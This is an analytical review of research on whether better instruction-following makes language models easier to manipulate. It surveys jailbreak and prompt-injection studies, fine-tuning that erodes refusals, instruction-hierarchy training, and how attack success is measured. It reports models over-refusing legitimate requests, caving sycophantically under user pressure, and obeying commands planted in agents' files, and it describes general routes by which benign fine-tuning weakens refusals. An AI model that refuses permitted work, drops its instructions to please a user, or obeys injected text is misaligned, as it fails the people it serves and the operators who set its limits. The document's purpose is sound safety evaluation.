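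Sun and Miceli-Barone's translation study is the main evidence that training can improve a model's judgement as well as its ability to follow instructions. They asked models to translate questions, some of which began with a command to answer the question instead of translating it. Larger GPT-3 models followed the command more often than smaller ones when translating from English into German or French. The early InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, had the same problem. But two later GPT-3.5 models, the same size as the largest of the early InstructGPT models, reversed the trend. The Llama 2 chat models got worse from the small to the medium size, then improved at the largest.

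So instruction training did not consistently help or hurt. Sun and Miceli-Barone thought the GPT-3.5 models might have benefited from pretraining on code, instruction training, or both. Their measure was also crude, because they counted a translation as successful if it ended in a question mark. Some Llama 2 models without chat training passed by repeating the question in English. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that models must get worse at judgement as they get better at following instructions.

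Claude v1.3 shows judgement that its developer apparently trained on purpose. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had taught it to refuse harmful role play. Every role-play attack they tried on it failed, while one of the same attacks succeeded on 75% of requests to GPT-4. Claude refused even a harmless request framed as the same role play, so the training was imprecise. It was also narrow, because at least one of the other attacks still worked for each of the 32 harmful requests.

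In many models, the ability to judge whose instructions to follow therefore seems to have lagged behind the ability to carry them out, but this depended on what developers trained for. If developers put as much work into teaching a model to judge whose instructions to follow as into teaching it to follow them, the lag could disappear, and the argument, which depends on it, would fail for that model.

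### Necessary, but not in proportion

The argument is right that a model must follow instructions, at least in a loose sense, before anyone can manipulate it with words. But this does not show that a model that follows instructions better is easier to manipulate.

Suppose the furniture shop tries out three assistants. The first follows instructions poorly, and when a customer asks for a discount code, it writes about something unrelated. The second does whatever the latest message asks, so it writes the code. The third follows instructions more closely, including the shop's ban on discounts, so it refuses. Each assistant follows instructions better than the one before it, but the shop is easier to cheat with the second than with either of the others.

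## Experiments that change a model's training

The furniture shop's three assistants could all be the same model with different extra training. Then only the training could explain why one of them gave away the discount. Models from different developers differ in many other ways that could also explain it.

Some researchers train a model on more instructions, with no examples of refusal, and check whether it becomes easier to misuse. Others train a model to resist manipulation and check whether it follows instructions less well or refuses more harmless requests. If the byproduct view is right, improving either instruction following or resistance to manipulation should worsen the other.

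### Four kinds of training at three sizes

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had 324 crowdworkers try to make Anthropic's assistants say harmful things. The workers made 38,961 attempts, mostly in conversations of one to four turns, without knowing which model they were talking to. The models came in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters), and each size came in four versions:

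- a plain model, which saw one sample conversation so that it would reply like an assistant
- a prompted model, which saw 14 conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant
- a filtered model, which wrote 16 responses at a time, from which a separate scoring model picked the two least harmful
- a model trained with human feedback, which learned to earn high marks from the same scoring model

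The researchers reported that the models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as their size increased, while size made little difference to the other three versions. That would count against the view that susceptibility to manipulation is a byproduct of the ability to follow instructions, since the larger models were also more capable.

However, the trend appears in only one of the two measures, the scoring model's marks, which those models had been trained to maximise. Each model also learned from a scoring model of its own size, so the largest one probably learned from the best scoring model. The attackers' ratings of their own success, from 0 to 4, showed no clear trend with size for any version, but these ratings are not very reliable either. When reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations, their agreement on how well the attacks had worked was only 0.32, on a scale where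 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

The flat results for the plain models are weak evidence about manipulation, because those models had no trained refusals for an attacker to overcome. The filtered models were the hardest to attack at every size, but Ganguli and colleagues attributed this to evasive answers. In informal tests, they got harmful output from the model trained with human feedback by asking it to play a malevolent character, which they described as exploiting its helpfulness. They did not include a version trained only to be helpful, so the experiment can't show how much helpfulness alone adds to the risk.

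### Harmless lessons that weaken refusals

Later experiments came closer to isolating that effect. Businesses often fine-tune a chat model, or train it a little further, on their own examples. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models using Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of ordinary instructions with good responses. They gave each model harmful requests before and after one pass through the data, and GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 5. The table shows the share that scored 5, the most harmful.

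| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Nothing in the data encouraged the models to help with crimes. Training a model to regard itself as completely obedient increased harmful responses far more. A small set of such examples, also with no harmful content, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 0% to 87.3%.

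These results support the byproduct view only if the instructions themselves weakened the refusals, since further training of any kind might have done so. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this on eight newer chat models in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions, using three collections of instructions and two of narrower tasks (school mathematics problems and medical exam questions). They counted a model's refusals as weakened if the share of harmful requests it complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

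Lightweight training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs on seven of the models. Dolly weakened them in 18 of 21 runs, and a collection of coding instructions did so in 15 of 21. The mathematics and medical questions mostly didn't weaken refusals. For instance, Llama-3.1-8B began to answer a request for help robbing a bank after training on Alpaca, but still refused after the same amount of training on mathematics. The one exception was OLMo-2-13B, where training on mathematics raised compliance by 23 to 35 points.

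This contrast is good evidence that learning to carry out instructions has a side effect that other training usually lacks. But the contrast may depend on the training settings. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems substantially damaged its refusals, although the same problems left them intact in Cao and colleagues' tests. Qi and colleagues had already found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage.

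To see what had changed inside the models, Cao and colleagues also fitted a probe, a simple classifier run on a model's internal numbers, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in the original model. They then applied it to the fine-tuned versions. The probe separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly at the end of the user's request in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token before the response, the internal numbers for harmful requests had moved towards those for harmless ones, and the shift was largest in the models whose refusals had weakened most.

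So the fine-tuned models still registered that requests were harmful but refused them less often. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the link between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it, and that this explains why refusals are easy both to lose and to restore. A probe can show that a model contains information about harmfulness, but not that the model uses it. Still, the probe result makes it unlikely that fine-tuning erased what these models had learned about which requests were dangerous.

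These experiments show that training a model to answer, without also training it to refuse, makes refusals less common. None of them shows that the models became better at following instructions. They were already chat models, and a short period of training on Alpaca may not have improved them at all. The researchers also tested plain harmful requests, not conversations in which someone adapts to the model's replies.

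The damage is partly avoidable. When Qi and colleagues mixed 500 examples of safe behaviour into the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose to 19.7% instead of 31.8%, although 1,000 examples did no better than 250. *RefusalGuard* describes a fine-tuning method that protects the internal structure behind refusals. The method preserved refusals much better than ordinary fine-tuning did, and mathematics scores stayed competitive.

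### Teaching a model to rank its instructions

Other researchers have tried to improve a model's judgement about whom to obey. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, argued that models are open to attack because they often give the same priority to instructions from the system prompt, the user and a web page. At OpenAI, they gave two copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo general training, but trained only one of them on examples of instructions with different priorities.

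In training, the model learned to follow lower-ranked instructions that were compatible with higher-ranked ones, as when a customer asks a car dealer's assistant to speak Spanish. When the two conflicted, it learned to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction, or to refuse if that wasn't possible.

The copy with this extra training resisted every kind of attack better than the copy without it, by as much as 63% for attempts to extract the system prompt. Its resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30%, although the training included no jailbreaks. The two copies did about equally well on tests of general ability, but the more resistant one refused more harmless questions about its system prompt and more harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues point out that a model could defeat prompt injection by never following lower-ranked text,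 but that this would badly damage its instruction-following, so the difficulty is in teaching it which lower-ranked instructions to follow.

Instruction-following data can be used to train a model to resist conflicting requests. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) takes a set of tasks with checkable demands, puts the demands in the system prompt, and rewrites some of the users' requests to conflict with them. A model trained on this data practises the skill that IFEval measures, but it also has to keep to the operator's demands when a user asks for something else.

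In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) warned that this approach could encourage over-refusal and noted that its attacks were fixed in advance. When they trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini, an attacker model kept writing new conflicts between instructions as the target improved, and a short program graded each response. The tasks were easy, such as keeping a PIN secret or including a certain word, so that failures would come from ranking the instructions wrongly and not from lack of ability. Some requests only looked forbidden, and the model failed if it refused them.

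| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Obeying the system prompt's checkable demands (System IFEval) | 92% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 83% | 83% |
| Harmless requests handled properly (TensorTrust) | 91% | 90% |
| Chats in which its response beat that of OpenAI's older o1 | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

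The human attackers could refine their attempts and earned a bounty for succeeding. They averaged 33 attempts per task against the original model and 52 against the retrained one, so the attackers' lower success rate against it was not due to less effort.

The model became more resistant to manipulation and better at following its operator's instructions. Its score for handling harmless requests fell by only one point. Its scores on AlpacaEval and in the comparison with o1 fell by 5 or 6 points, but these are closer to measures of helpfulness. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues treat the comparison with o1 as a measure of instruction-following, though like AlpacaEval, it depends on which response a judge prefers. Both declines are modest, and without margins of error it is hard to tell how much of them is real.

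The researchers then repeated the training without the requests that only looked forbidden. Average resistance rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for handling harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and the helpfulness score on sensitive conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. A developer who looked only at attack success would have preferred this version. The conflict that the byproduct view describes is real here, but training on requests that only looked forbidden removed most of it.

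Ranking instructions still has limits. When the researchers trained an attacker model against the finished GPT-5-Mini, the attacker's success rate started low and climbed gradually. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that as the number of ranks grew from 6 to 12, the instructions that took priority were no harder to carry out, but accuracy fell in every model tested, and more reasoning did not solve the problem.

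### Safety training for whole conversations

Most of these tests involve a clash between two instructions, but a customer could spend six messages talking an assistant into a discount without ever giving an instruction that openly contradicts the shop's. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, therefore trained models on whole conversations. An attacker model and a target model talked for up to five rounds, and both learned from the results before the next set of conversations. The target was rewarded for each response based on how the conversation eventually turned out, so it could learn that an innocent-looking concession in the second round led to trouble in the fifth. Its rewards covered helpfulness as well as safety, and the training included harmless prompts.

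The researchers applied this method and two earlier ones, HARM and MART, to two older 7-billion-parameter models. The attack figures come from the strongest version of their own attacker.

| Model | Added safety training | Multi-turn attack success | AlpacaEval | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 74.5% | 78.4 | 28.3% |
| Zephyr-7B | HARM | 52.5% | 73.9 | 24.7% |
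| Zephyr-7B | MART | 48.5% | 74.8 | 25.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | MTSA | 23.5% | 77.5 | 23.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | None | 50.5% | 71.4 | 34.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | HARM | 39.0% | 64.1 | 26.4% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | MART | 36.5% | 66.2 | 27.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | MTSA | 24.0% | 70.2 | 25.2% |

MTSA gave the most resistance to attacks and changed AlpacaEval scores the least. Scores on MT-Bench, the other preference test, also barely changed. If resistance could only come at the expense of helpfulness, the method that gave the most resistance should have reduced helpfulness the most.

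To check whether the target had only learned to recognise one attacker's habits, the researchers tested Zephyr against two multi-turn attacks from other projects. The training also helped against these attacks, reducing the success rate of one from 43.5% to 12.5% and the other from 57.5% to 19.5%.

The over-refusal figures are less trustworthy because the paper's main results show over-refusal falling after MTSA, as in the table above, while its text reports a 5.62% increase. The experiment also has no instruction-following test like IFEval, so its results only bear on helpfulness. Both models were very easy to attack before MTSA, which left plenty of room for improvement.

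### Giving in to a mistaken user

A model's readiness to agree also helps someone who manipulates it over several turns. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model adopts a user's opinion even though the opinion is wrong. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun et al., 2025) introduces SYCON Bench, a test in which a user keeps up the pressure for five turns. The paper compares several chat models with their base models, the versions from before chat training. Base models don't normally hold conversations, so the researchers gave them sample dialogues to imitate.

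In one part of the test, the model has to defend an assigned side in a debate, and the user then says only that they disagree. The table shows how often a model that first argued for its side still did so in its second response.

| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 71% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 45% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92% | 86% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 100% | 98% |
| Llama 70B | 100% | 99% |
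| Qwen-2.5-72B | 89% | 100% |

Hong and colleagues concluded that this kind of training amplifies sycophancy. Their results support this conclusion for the two smallest models, where the effect is very large, but barely support it for the others. Results on the rest of the test are mixed. The chat version gave in sooner in five of the six pairs when users pressed a stereotype, but it held out longer in four of the six when users insisted on a factual mistake.

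The debate result also fits poorly with the claim about instruction-following. The researchers had told the model to maintain its side, so if it switched, it disobeyed that instruction in order to agree with a user who had given no reason. That looks more like excessive helpfulness, in the narrow sense of giving users what they want, than good instruction-following.

Two papers that introduce newer tests criticize this method. *FIGS* (2026) notes that SYCON Bench counts any change of position as a failure and never has the user offer a valid reason, so it can't distinguish firmness from stubbornness. *SPINE* (2026) replaces the short, prepared dialogues with conversations of up to 25 turns, in which each challenge responds to the model's last reply. This is much closer to how a manipulator works.

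An instruction can protect a model from pressure, but only if the model keeps following it. Hong and colleagues also told models not to be sycophantic. With that instruction, GPT-4o first gave in to a stereotype at turn 2.97 on average, compared with 1.23 without it. But Llama-3.1-8B changed sides sooner in debates, at turn 1.76 instead of 2.44.

### Written warnings and trained resistance

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of protective instructions in *INFUSE*. They tested prompt injection by planting hostile commands in the files and other material that agents read during long computer tasks, such as repairing software. To compare defences, they chose 20 attacks and up to 10 tasks on which five models were especially vulnerable. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time.

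The researchers then marked off the user's task in the prompt, told the agent to follow nothing else, and repeated a short reminder after everything it read. The attacks' success rate fell to 14.3%. Separate programs that screened the material for attacks reduced it only to about 44%. The models' parameters were the same with and without the warnings, so the improvement must have come from the agents following the defender's instructions. A similar warning had helped much less when Lan and colleagues tested it on a single, older model.

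The effect on the agents' task completion varied. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's rate rose by 42.4 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 8.6, presumably because the attacks no longer distracted them, while Gemma-3-12B's fell by 16.9. These figures are approximate because four of the five models faced the warnings on only seven tasks. Those tasks were also unusually hard, and attacks succeeded only 19.6% of the time across the whole benchmark.

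Nguyen and colleagues also compared two of Meta's Llama models with Meta-SecAlign, versions of the same models trained to resist prompt injection. On the same 400 combinations of task and attack, the attacks' success rate fell from 25.8% to 11.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 29.6% to 7.8% for the 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model was no more resistant than the smaller one before this training, so its size can't explain why it was more resistant afterward.

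Attackers in a public competition sometimes overcame that resistance. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition, in which 464 people attacked 13 models, including the larger Meta-SecAlign. Attacks succeeded against every model, in 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts. Because some attacks worked across many scenarios and several model families, the organisers suspected a basic weakness in how models follow instructions.

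### The price of separating them

The GPT-5-Mini experiment is enough to reject the claim that a model must become easier to manipulate as it gets better at following instructions. After retraining, the model was better at resisting manipulation and at following instructions, when those included the operator's. The evidence that a model can gain resistance without becoming less helpful is slightly weaker, because users liked the retrained model a little less. If that loss were an unavoidable result of resistance, it should not depend heavily on the choice of training data, but losses in helpfulness varied widely between methods. Removing one kind of training example made GPT-5-Mini much less helpful and only slightly more resistant. Zephyr lost five times as many AlpacaEval points with HARM as with MTSA, though HARM stopped fewer than half as many attacks.

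A developer, or a business that customises a model, can still weaken its refusals as a side effect of training it on more ordinary instructions. Keeping a model both good at following instructions and resistant to manipulation therefore requires repeatedly training it on new attacks and on harmless requests that resemble them, and rerunning safety tests after each update. Even then, people paid to attack the retrained GPT-5-Mini succeeded on about one task in nine.

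## Weak models can look safe because they refuse or fail

An attack on a language model succeeds only if the model tries to comply and is able to. A low attack success rate can therefore come from a model that resists manipulation or from one too incompetent to give the manipulator anything useful:

P(success) = P(tries) × P(able, given that it tries)

Suppose the furniture shop tests two assistants with the same attempts to get a discount code. The weaker one agrees 80% of the time, but only 30% of the codes it writes work at the checkout, so its attack success rate is 0.8 × 0.3 = 24%. The stronger one agrees only 30% of the time, but 90% of its codes work, so its rate is 0.3 × 0.9 = 27%.

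The two assistants have similar rates but need different remedies. The weaker assistant agrees too often, and its rate would fall to 9% if it agreed as rarely as the stronger one. The stronger assistant already agrees rarely, and making it refuse more often might turn away customers who deserve a refund. The shop would do better to limit what the stronger assistant can do, for example by having a manager check its codes. If only 30% of the codes passed the check, its rate would also be 9%.

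Now suppose the shop upgrades the weaker assistant to a version that gives in just as often as before but writes codes as well as the stronger one. Its rate would triple to 72%. That would look like evidence for the byproduct view, even though only the assistant's ability to write codes had changed.

*Willing but Unable* (Carleo, Liguori and colleagues, 2026) measured willingness and ability separately. The researchers asked three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder to add a particular security flaw to safe programs. The 14-billion-parameter model refused every time, and the 3-billion one almost never did. After the researchers removed the models' refusals, the large model succeeded 88% to 97% of the time and the small one 25% to 48%. Willingness can also depend heavily on the test material, since the unmodified 7-billion model refused 73% of requests based on one collection of programs and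 5% of those based on another.

### Refusing harmless requests too

Over-refusal also lowers attack success rates. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) measured it in *OR-Bench* by having a language model rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones that sound risky, such as a question about legitimate ways to keep assets from being discovered. They kept the prompts that at least two of three models judged safe. They tested 32 models on about 1,000 of the hardest harmless prompts and 600 harmful ones.

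Models that refused more harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean both measures ranked the models identically. Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of the hard harmless prompts. Mistral's models refused very few of them, but answered about 20% more of the harmful prompts than the Claude models did. The hard prompts exaggerate the problem because the researchers selected prompts that several leading models had refused.

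This correlation had exceptions, so it doesn't show that a model can resist misuse only by becoming less helpful. One version of GPT-4 Turbo and the last version of GPT-3.5 Turbo both refused 12.7% of the hard harmless prompts, yet the GPT-4 models were much safer. Extra caution also reduced helpfulness more in some models than in others. When Cui and colleagues added a system prompt asking for helpful and safe answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about 35% more harmful prompts and 55% more harmless ones, while Mistral Large refused about 20% more harmful prompts and 10% more harmless ones.

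Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found almost no correlation (−0.03) across 21 open-weight models between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it produced unsafe output. Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of harmless prompts but still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of harmful ones. The corresponding rates for Qwen-2.5-7B were 0.8% and 0.16%.

The two correlations measure different things. Cui and colleagues counted refusals of both kinds of prompt, so a general readiness to refuse raises both figures. Al Hasan and Biswas counted unsafe output, so a model that answers a harmful prompt harmlessly scores well without refusing. Several of their models also produced almost no unsafe output, which left little variation to correlate. A good score on plain requests also doesn't imply resistance to manipulation, since a Qwen-2.5-7B model was the easiest to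 attack in Yu and colleagues' tests of prompt injection.

Over-refusal persists in newer tests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition where every request was legitimate. Models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, with rates from 6.6% for an open-source model to 19.5% for a safety-focused one. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of similar requests without them. A model that reacts to vocabulary may look resistant in a test full of alarming words but still comply with a manipulator who avoids them. The customer in the garden bench example similarly avoided asking for a discount.

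Developers can reduce over-refusal without giving up safety. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) removed the refusal statement from the example responses used in safety training. The resulting models refused fewer harmless requests, with no consistent loss of safety on four sets of jailbreak-style prompts.

### Answers that are no use to the attacker

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, proposed a score that takes account of both willingness and ability:

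score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, while the ratings for how specific and how convincing an answer is run from 0 to 1. An answer rated 0.25 for being specific and 0.75 for being convincing gets an overall score of 0.5. Refusals and answers with no useful content both get 0, so the score is a good measure of how much an attacker gains, but you can't tell from a score of 0 whether the model was unwilling or unable to help.

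Cruder methods count any response without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack. One such method overstated success by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1 when Souly and colleagues compared it with human ratings of 1,361 responses. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that translate a request into a language for which models have little training data. The success rate was 96.0% when measured by searching for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a language model scored the responses using Souly and colleagues' criteria. Of the 50 final responses from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English.

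So an incompetent model can look vulnerable under one scoring method and safe under another. Only mistaking incompetence for safety makes weak models look better than strong ones, which could falsely support the byproduct view.

An attack can also make a model less capable. Souly and colleagues showed this with 37 kinds of attack. They first tested Dolphin, a model whose makers had removed its safety training, so any change in its answers had to come from a change in ability. The attacks best at stopping other models from refusing tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. They then gave GPT-4o harmless MMLU questions with the same attacks applied. Again, the attacks that most reduced refusals tended to lower its score.

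It is hard to judge the quality of a harmful answer, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and biology. They then attacked the models and recorded separately how often they answered and how often those answers were correct. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the model's normal accuracy that the attack destroys:

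tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. One attack cut its accuracy to about 8%, a relative drop of 91%, while many-shot jailbreaking hardly reduced it. The loss of accuracy therefore depends heavily on the attack.

In that study, larger Llama models did not lose less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that larger models did lose less among newer models from Anthropic, where they work. Across 28 attacks and five science tests, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. Most of these attacks disguised the text, and weaker models often could not decode it. The researchers also tried ten ways of asking each question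 and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. These differences may explain why the two studies disagree.

If Zhu and colleagues' result holds generally, attack success rates underestimate how often models give in to attacks, and more so for weak models than for strong ones. A strong model that gives in will usually give a good answer, so its attack success rate is close to the rate at which it gives in. A weak model may give in but fail to give a good answer, so its attack success rate may be far below the rate at which it gives in.

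### Do small models refuse more?

Small models sometimes refuse more harmless requests than larger models in the same family. The table shows how often some of the models tested in OR-Bench refused the harmless prompts in its hard set.

| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (7B, 13B, 70B) | 87.4% | 91.0% | 96.0% |
| Qwen-1.5 (7B, 32B, 72B) | 39.2% | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| Llama-3 (8B, 70B) | 69.3% | – | 37.7% |
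| Llama-3.1 (8B, 70B, 405B) | 31.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemma-2 (9B, 27B) | 80.0% | – | 62.0% |

The smallest model refused the most in the three newer families and the least in the two older ones. The Llama-2 figures may help explain why Panfilov and colleagues found the early Llama models unusually hard to attack for their capability.

A model that refuses harmless prompts may still give in to attacks, and small models usually resist attacks less well than large ones. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an average vulnerability of 0.784 for models with 150 million parameters, 0.703 at 300 million and 0.491 at 1 billion. The smallest models refused less than half of the attacks. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) found that within the Llama and Qwen families, larger models were much less vulnerable. Phi-3.5-mini did well despite its small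 size, but its result was the least stable in the study.

Other tests show no steady trend with model size. In *JailBound* (2026), the most vulnerable models in the Qwen and Gemma families were medium-sized. *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (2026) tested seven open-weight models, from 8 to 120 billion parameters, on reading safety notices for pilots and found attack success rates between 52.9% and 63.9%. The margins of error overlapped, and the test had no matched control, so it is only weak evidence that size makes no difference.

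A small model's low harmfulness score can still reflect real resistance. *LJ-Bench* (2026) checked whether Gemma-2B scored low because it refused or because it could not write a detailed answer. It refused 62.9% to 92.4% of requests, depending on the attack, and when it complied, its answers were about as specific as larger models'. When another small model does well, as Gemma-3-1B did in Cisco's comparison of open-weight models, it needs the same kind of check before anyone credits or dismisses its resistance.

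### Agents that fail or run out of money

Even a weak agent may manage to obey a planted command, because doing so may be much easier than doing the user's task. Nguyen and colleagues scored each attack in the INFUSE tests of prompt injection in two ways. A language model judged whether the planted command had influenced the agent's actions, even if the agent never finished carrying it out. A separate program checked for concrete results, such as an altered file. The first measure is closer to P(tries) and the second to P(success). The researchers also ran most of the models on the same tasks without an attack.

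| Model | Harmless tasks completed | Acted on the planted command, according to the judge | Program found a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.5% | 29.9% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.0% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5% | 3.2% | 11.4% |

Llama-3.2-3B performed its tasks poorly, but it was still more vulnerable than GPT-5 by the judge's measure. By the program's measure, GPT-5 was clearly more vulnerable, apparently because it carried out nearly every planted command it accepted, while Llama-3.2-3B carried out only about half. A comparison using only the program's measure would suggest that the more capable model was easier to manipulate, when it may only have been better at completing the commands it accepted.

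These ratios are rough because the program sometimes counted an agent's ordinary actions as the result of an attack, and the judge missed some successful attacks. In a sample that people also labelled, the judge missed 24 of the 60 runs in which they thought the agent had complied.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of all 19 models, at 3.2% by the judge's measure. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this should not count as resistance, because a limit on the cost of each run had cut its work short. An agent that stops early has less chance to read a planted command or act on it. Sonnet also completed fewer harmless tasks than Haiku, a smaller model from the same developer, and the program found slightly more successful attacks against Sonnet than against Haiku.

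No model openly refused in more than 1.0% of its attacked runs, so refusals explain almost none of the low attack rates. An agent can also resist by ignoring the planted command and continuing its task, but a low attack rate alone doesn't show whether the agent did that, failed, or ran out of money.

### What a fair comparison has to measure

Suppose the furniture shop tests three more assistants, and manipulators get a working discount code from each of them in 9% of attempts. The shop also tests each assistant on matched harmless conversations, in which a customer who really is owed a £20 refund asks for it over six messages, in much the same tone as the manipulator. It then asks each assistant harmless questions that sound suspicious, such as whether the shop ever lowers its prices.

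| Measure | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Tries to comply when attacked | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Able, when it tries | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Completes matched harmless conversations | 45% | 10% | 93% |
| Refuses harmless questions that sound suspicious | 60% | 2% | 3% |

Only assistant C resists manipulation while remaining useful. A refuses many honest customers, and B gives in to nearly everyone but rarely produces a working code.

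The matched harmless conversations show whether a model could have done what the manipulator wanted. They should be as long as the attacks, need the same skills and have the same limits on time and cost. If B can't write a working code for a customer who is due one, its failure to write one for a manipulator doesn't show that it resisted. Testers also need to report how many runs hit a limit, since a tight limit could spoil both sets of conversations.

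The **over-refusal rate** distinguishes A from C. Measuring it requires a separate test because even an overcautious model may not refuse anything in ordinary harmless conversations. Cui and colleagues found that randomly chosen everyday prompts produced very few refusals.

Scoring willingness and quality separately shows whether a weak model refused or tried and failed. Testers should record whether the model tried to comply, then rate only the answers where it did. For harmful requests, they can estimate quality using questions with known answers, as Nikolić and colleagues did.

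Even with these measurements, testers get few answers to rate from a very resistant model. If the model tries to comply in 1% of 500 attacks, they have five answers from which to estimate its ability. They then have to rely mainly on the harmless conversations, which may overstate how well the model would perform under attack, as the jailbreak tax shows.

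## How judges, attackers and counting rules distort comparisons

Suppose one tester reports that attacks on a model succeed 20% of the time, and another reports 80% for a different model. The second model may be much easier to manipulate, but the first tester may also have used a stricter judge, a weaker attacker or fewer tries. Any of these differences could produce a gap between two equally resistant models.

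Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that success rates can be compared only if both estimate the same quantity and measure it validly. Their example is a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the standard treatment. That comparison can't show that the drug is better, however many patients take part.

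The choice of attack goals can break the second condition. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" requests, each meant to violate AI companies' usage policies. Even without an attack, reported success rates ranged from 31% to 52% across models. Some of the requests, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, did not violate the policies on any reasonable reading. Of the ten requests about political activities, the researchers considered only one a clear violation. A test like this counts a good answer to a harmless question as a successful attack, so it makes helpful models look easier to manipulate and falsely supports the byproduct view.

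### What a judge's errors do to a success rate

A judge can miss a real success or raise a false alarm by counting a failed attack as a success. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. If *a* is the true success rate, then:

expected measured rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

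Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two models succeed equally often and the judge is equally accurate on both, but the measured success rates differ by 14 percentage points. The table shows the calculation for 100 attempts on each model.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 50 |
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Real successes recognised | 38 | 45 |
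| False alarms | 8 | 15 |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge makes 20 mistakes on each model. On model A most of them are misses, and on model B most are false alarms.

A judge with the same error rates on both models would shrink a real gap between them but wouldn't create a false one. The measured gap would equal the true gap multiplied by the difference between the judge's true positive rate and its false positive rate. If those rates were 90% and 30%, a true gap of 60 points would be measured as 36.

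A model's measured rate differs from its true rate by the judge's false alarms minus its misses, as a share of all attempts. This difference can't be larger than the share of attempts the judge gets wrong. So if two models have the same true rate, the gap between their measured rates can't exceed the sum of the judge's error shares for the two models. For the judge alone to create a 60-point gap, those shares would have to add up to at least 60 points.

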